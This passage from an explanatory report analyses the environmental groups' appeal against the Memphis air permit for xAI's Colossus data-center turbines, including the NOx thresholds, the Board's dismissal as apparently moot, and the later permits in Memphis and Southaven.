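The remaining question is whether the site was a major source on 2 July 2025. SELC's estimate for the turbines running outside the permit, at least 560 tons of NOx a year, is more than double the threshold, so the site would fall below the threshold only if the true figure were less than half the estimate. The NAACP therefore said that the Department had wrongly classified the data center as a new minor source and should have required a permit for a major modification.

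The Department replied that the temporary turbines had no bearing on an application for 15 permanent ones. That is correct if the temporary turbines were nonroad engines, but otherwise the reply has little support. xAI's statement to WREG that the temporary turbines were out of service does little to strengthen the reply, because it came two weeks after the permit, and the type of permit depends on what was at the site when xAI made the change.

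### Whether removing the old turbines could have offset the new ones

A company can sometimes avoid the stricter review by shutting down old equipment as it installs new equipment. The change is a major modification only if emissions rise significantly after subtracting the reductions that the rules allow the company to count. A filing in the Environmental Defense Fund's online library describes how Duke Energy avoided major-source review for new gas turbines at its Marshall Steam Station by subtracting the expected reductions from retiring two coal units. A federal appeals court has since upheld EPA's rule for deciding when changes at major sources trigger a new review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

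On paper, the same subtraction would have worked easily in Memphis. Replacing turbines that could emit 560 tons with ones that could emit 87 gives a large reduction, even if the old turbines had run for only a fraction of the year.

The legal obstacles are more serious. A reduction earns credit only if the authorities can enforce it from the time construction begins. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines, so it probably could not have required xAI to remove them. The rules also limit credit to the lower of what the old equipment actually emitted and what it was allowed to emit. SELC could have argued that turbines running without a required permit had no allowed emissions, so removing them earned no credit. Otherwise a company could install dirty turbines illegally, remove them a year later and use the reduction to avoid review of their replacements.

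The Department also could not have made the offset argument without giving up its main argument, that the temporary turbines were not part of the stationary source. To take credit for removing them, it would have had to treat them as part of that source.

### What the stricter permit would have required

For a major modification, the Department would have had to set BACT limits itself for each pollutant with a significant increase. xAI would have had to show that the added pollution would not cause or contribute to a violation of national air standards, or take up more than the permitted share of the gap between current pollution levels and those standards. The rules also require a study of effects on visibility, soils and vegetation, and can require up to a year of air monitoring before the application. The Department has up to a year after receiving a complete application to decide, and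 the company may not start building in the meantime.

The stricter permit might not have cut NOx by much, since the 15 turbines already had catalysts and a limit of 2 ppm. It would have had more effect on the timetable and on what the neighbors knew about the air before the turbines started. xAI applied in January 2025 and received its permit six months later. A year of monitoring and a full review could have extended the wait well into 2026. That would have been a serious problem for xAI, which had brought in turbines because it would not wait for a substation.

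### What the groups asked for

SELC asked the Board to declare that large turbines can't be nonroad engines, and to either vacate the permit or send it back to the Department. If the Board had sent it back, the Department would have had to reconsider the application, counting the earlier turbines.

The declaration was aimed at xAI's next site, since it could not affect the temporary turbines at Colossus if, as xAI said, they were already out of service. The NAACP's statement on the appeal cited reports that an xAI representative had talked about "copying and pasting" the company's approach at a second data center, in Whitehaven. According to the complaint in the federal suit, xAI began installing turbines across the state line in Southaven two weeks after SELC filed the appeal, again without a permit.

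## The hearing, the dismissal and what followed

xAI answered the appeal on 16 July 2025, the day SELC filed it. In a statement to WREG, the company called the appeal "baseless, politically driven" and full of "legal fiction". The same statement included its claim that the temporary turbines were already out of service, and by SELC's account their absence later decided the case.

The Tri-State Defender reported that before the hearing, xAI and the Department moved to dismiss the appeal. A motion to dismiss asks a tribunal to end a case without a full hearing of the evidence, usually because the case has a defect that no evidence could fix.

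No published account explains why the Board took until 15 December to hear the case. Collierville's 60-day limit applies to the hearing itself, but Tennessee Lookout described the rule as a deadline for setting a hearing date. If the Memphis code works that way, the Board could have complied by setting the December date in September. The parties may also have agreed to wait while they exchanged briefs on the motion. xAI had its argument for dismissal ready in July, so the argument did not arise from the delay.

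### Seven hours at the University of Memphis

The Board met in a theater at the University of Memphis. Hundreds of people attended in the morning and dozens in the afternoon. Sheriff's deputies were present and visitors could bring only clear bags, which added to the tension, according to Wurm, a photojournalist at MLK50. Supporters and opponents of xAI sat in the same audience, and some opponents held signs. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, appears in the Associated Press photographs collected in BTA's *Memphis xAI* (2025).

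Before the lawyers began, the Board heard six members of the public from each side. It drew the opponents' names at random from comment cards, the Memphis Flyer reported. Nobody had handed in a card in favor of xAI, so the chair, Randy Womack, told the audience he would call on people the company had named. The even split did not reflect opinion in the room, although it made sense for a dispute between two parties. At the Department's public meeting in April, every commenter had opposed the permit, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center.

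Jasmine Bernard, an opponent, said that xAI had repeatedly shown itself to be a major polluter in a county that already had an F for ozone, presumably from the American Lung Association's annual grades. Batsell Booker, who lives in Boxtown, told the Board, "I have been dumped on a lot by the city." Other speakers complained that the city and county had given the public too little say.

On xAI's side, Melody Freeman, who runs the Greater Memphis Workforce Development board, praised what her organization had achieved in "collaboration with xAI". Briana Hamilton, the company's manager for health, safety and environment, said that xAI set standards that were "truly unmatched" and would do the right thing "even when no one is watching". The residents had come to talk about their air. The Board was about to rule on the motion to dismiss, which would decide whether there was still a case to hear,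 but none of the remarks that reporters quoted, from either side, dealt with it.

SELC told the Board that its job was to hold the Department to the law, and that technology companies would look to its decision when planning their next sites. CTC Property's lawyer, from Butler Snow, argued that the rules on temporary turbines were ill-defined. "It's clear as mud as to what the law is," he said. David Ayliffe of Baker Donelson, representing the Department, agreed that the rules were ambiguous but said that the Department had consulted EPA several times and learned that temporary turbines needed no permit. In his view, the Department had been right both to exempt the temporary turbines and to issue the permit for the permanent ones.

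The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it sounds, because SELC had asked the Board to say what the rule meant, and an appeals body is most useful when a rule is unclear. Unclear law can be a good reason not to punish a company that misread it, but SELC hadn't asked the Board to punish anyone. The argument would be stronger if the Board had to defer to the Department's reading of unclear rules, but none of the reports mentions an argument about deference.

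xAI's lawyers also said that air quality had improved since the turbines arrived, citing the government website AirNow, and pointed to the city's two days of samples. Neither point answered the appeal, which turned on potential to emit.

The session lasted seven hours, but SELC describes it as a hearing on the motions, and no report mentions sworn witnesses. So the Department apparently never had to meet its burden of proof.

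### The vote and the reasons for it

Doris Boyd, David La Velle, Robert Rogers, Gideon Sarpong, Steve Sheridan and Womack voted to dismiss the appeal. L. Yu Lin voted against. The Board has nine seats, so two members were absent, did not vote, or had yet to be appointed. None of the reports gives Lin's reasons. One member, whom the Memphis Flyer does not name, said the decision had not been easy for a board of citizens.

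The Board does not appear to have published a written order or minutes, and the accounts of its reasoning differ:

- SELC's timeline gives the ground as mootness, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide.
- The Tri-State Defender reported that the removal of the temporary turbines counted in xAI's favor, and that most members agreed with CTC Property's lawyer that the rules were ill-defined.
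- The Memphis Flyer reported that EPA's advice to the Department led the Board to decide that the permit met legal requirements.
- Hardiman (2025), in *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid*, likewise described the Board as upholding the permit, though with doubts about gas turbines.

Amanda Garcia, SELC's senior attorney, told reporters after the vote that the Board had dismissed the appeal without considering the law or the merits.

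The Board most likely dismissed the appeal as moot. It was voting on a motion to dismiss, and a tribunal that found a permit lawful would normally deny the appeal instead. Reporters can easily write that a board found a permit "valid" when it only dismissed the appeal. The Tri-State Defender listed the six as voting to approve the permit, though the Department had approved it five months earlier. Its remark about the removed turbines also fits mootness much better than a ruling on the permit.

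SELC has an interest in describing the dismissal as procedural, because a procedural dismissal doesn't reject its legal argument. The six members may also have voted yes for different reasons. If some thought the case was moot and others trusted EPA's advice, each account could be partly right.

### Whether the appeal was moot

A case is moot when later events mean that a ruling would make no practical difference to the parties. Courts dismiss such cases to avoid advising on disputes that no longer exist. The Board could sensibly follow the same principle, although it is not a court.

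xAI and the Department had a respectable argument about the temporary turbines. SELC agreed that the turbines were gone, so the Board couldn't order xAI to remove them, and declaring that they had needed a permit would not have changed anything at Colossus.

However, courts in Tennessee, as elsewhere, make exceptions to mootness, and two fit this case fairly well. One applies when a party voluntarily stops the disputed conduct, since it could otherwise end every case by stopping and then start again. xAI removed its turbines after the NAACP had threatened to sue, and no regulator had ordered it to. The other applies to conduct that can recur but always ends before anyone can review it. The Department set out its reasoning for the 364-day exemption more than a year after xAI's first turbines arrived, and the Board heard the appeal five and a half months after that. At that pace, a company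 could install turbines, run them for most of a year and remove them before the Board ruled.

The defense had an answer to this too. Such exceptions usually require some chance that the same dispute will recur, and by December 2025 xAI was putting its unpermitted turbines in Mississippi, where the Board has no authority. An xAI affiliate had bought the Southaven site on the day of the appeal. The Board could reasonably have doubted that xAI would bring temporary turbines to Shelby County again. But any company could use the Department's policy, and Garcia complained after the vote that the Board had left in place "what we believe is an unlawful policy".

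The case for mootness is weak, however, for the challenge to the permit. CTC Property still held the permit and had 15 turbines that depended on it. Vacating the permit would have had a major practical effect, because the company would have had to stop the turbines or find some other authorization.

The removal of the temporary turbines didn't necessarily make SELC's objection to the permit moot, because the type of permit depended on what was at the site on 2 July. The defense could have argued that it did, since the objection rested on SELC's claim about those turbines. If the Board dismissed both parts of the appeal as moot, its decision was defensible on the declaration SELC wanted but probably wrong on the permit.

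### The policy on temporary turbines

The dismissal ended any suspension of the permit that the appeal had caused. Several members still expressed significant concerns about the Department's decisions, according to SELC. Hardiman reported that day that the outcome might come with a policy change.

EPA issued its revised turbine rule on 9 January 2026, 25 days after the vote. In a letter announced on 15 January, SELC asked the Board on behalf of both groups to make sure that the Department brought its policy into line with the rule (NAACP, 2026). LaTricea Adams, who heads Young, Gifted & Green, demanded that the Board hold another public meeting immediately. Garcia said that the groups expected "swift action" from local health leaders.

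The letter could not reopen the appeal, but the Board could have taken the matter up as a complaint that the health director had failed to act. There is no public record that the Board replied or held the meeting, or that the Department withdrew or revised its policy. SELC's timeline of the dispute, which runs to May 2026, mentions none of these, and SELC is unlikely to have left out a change it had demanded for more than a year. The Department may have dropped its position without announcing it, or it may have had no reason to revisit the policy if no other company had asked to use it. Its only known published position is the one from July 2025.

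### Review in the courts

The groups could have petitioned a Tennessee court to review the dismissal. The usual deadline is 60 days from the order, which would have been around mid-February 2026. There is no public record of a petition. In March 2026, Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, wrote that the groups "are also challenging" the Memphis permit, but named no court or filing and may have meant the appeal that the Board had already dismissed. SELC's timeline lists the federal suit over Southaven and the appeal against the permit there, but nothing in a Tennessee court.

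If the groups did let the deadline pass, they had plausible reasons. A judge who disagreed with the Board about mootness would probably have sent the case back for a decision on the merits, adding months of waiting. EPA had by then published a statement that supported the groups' reading of the law. The unpermitted turbines were now in Southaven, and on 13 February, 60 days after the Memphis vote, the NAACP sent xAI notice that it intended to sue over them.

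In Mississippi the groups also lost, but only after a hearing on the evidence. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026), state regulators issued a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, and the center appealed in April for the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green and a third group. The center argued that the permit relied on faulty data that understated the pollution. The state's permit board heard testimony on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Regulators Uphold Permit Authorizing Permanent Turbines at SpaceX Southaven Plant*. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* said the regulator had "ruled in favor of itself".

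### What replaces the permit

The Memphis permit expires on 2 January 2027, as Belanger reported when the Department issued it. The date matters less than it might seem because a construction permit covers the building and early running of a source, and an operating permit normally takes over from it. CTC Property has taken the next step by requesting an operating permit for 12 turbines instead of 15.

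In its notice of 7 April 2026, the Shelby County Health Department classified the project, like the original one, as not subject to the stricter review for major sources. It expected no significant effect on the surrounding air and gave the public 30 days to comment. The notice has no emissions figures. If the NOx limit falls in proportion to the number of turbines, it will drop from 87 tons a year to about 70. That is still well above the 40-ton threshold on which SELC based its objection, so removing three turbines would not by itself resolve that objection.

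The draft also adds the federal turbine standards that EPA had revised in January, so the Department was applying the new rule to the permanent turbines at Colossus within three months of its taking effect. Nobody had disputed that the permanent turbines were stationary sources, so this doesn't mean the Department had changed its mind about temporary ones.

No public record shows whether the Department has issued the operating permit. If it has, the January expiry is a formality. Otherwise, CTC Property will presumably need that permit or an extension to run the turbines lawfully after 2 January. The groups could appeal the operating permit to the Board as a new decision, but they would have to persuade the Board to consider turbines that left the site in 2025, which it has already declined to do once.
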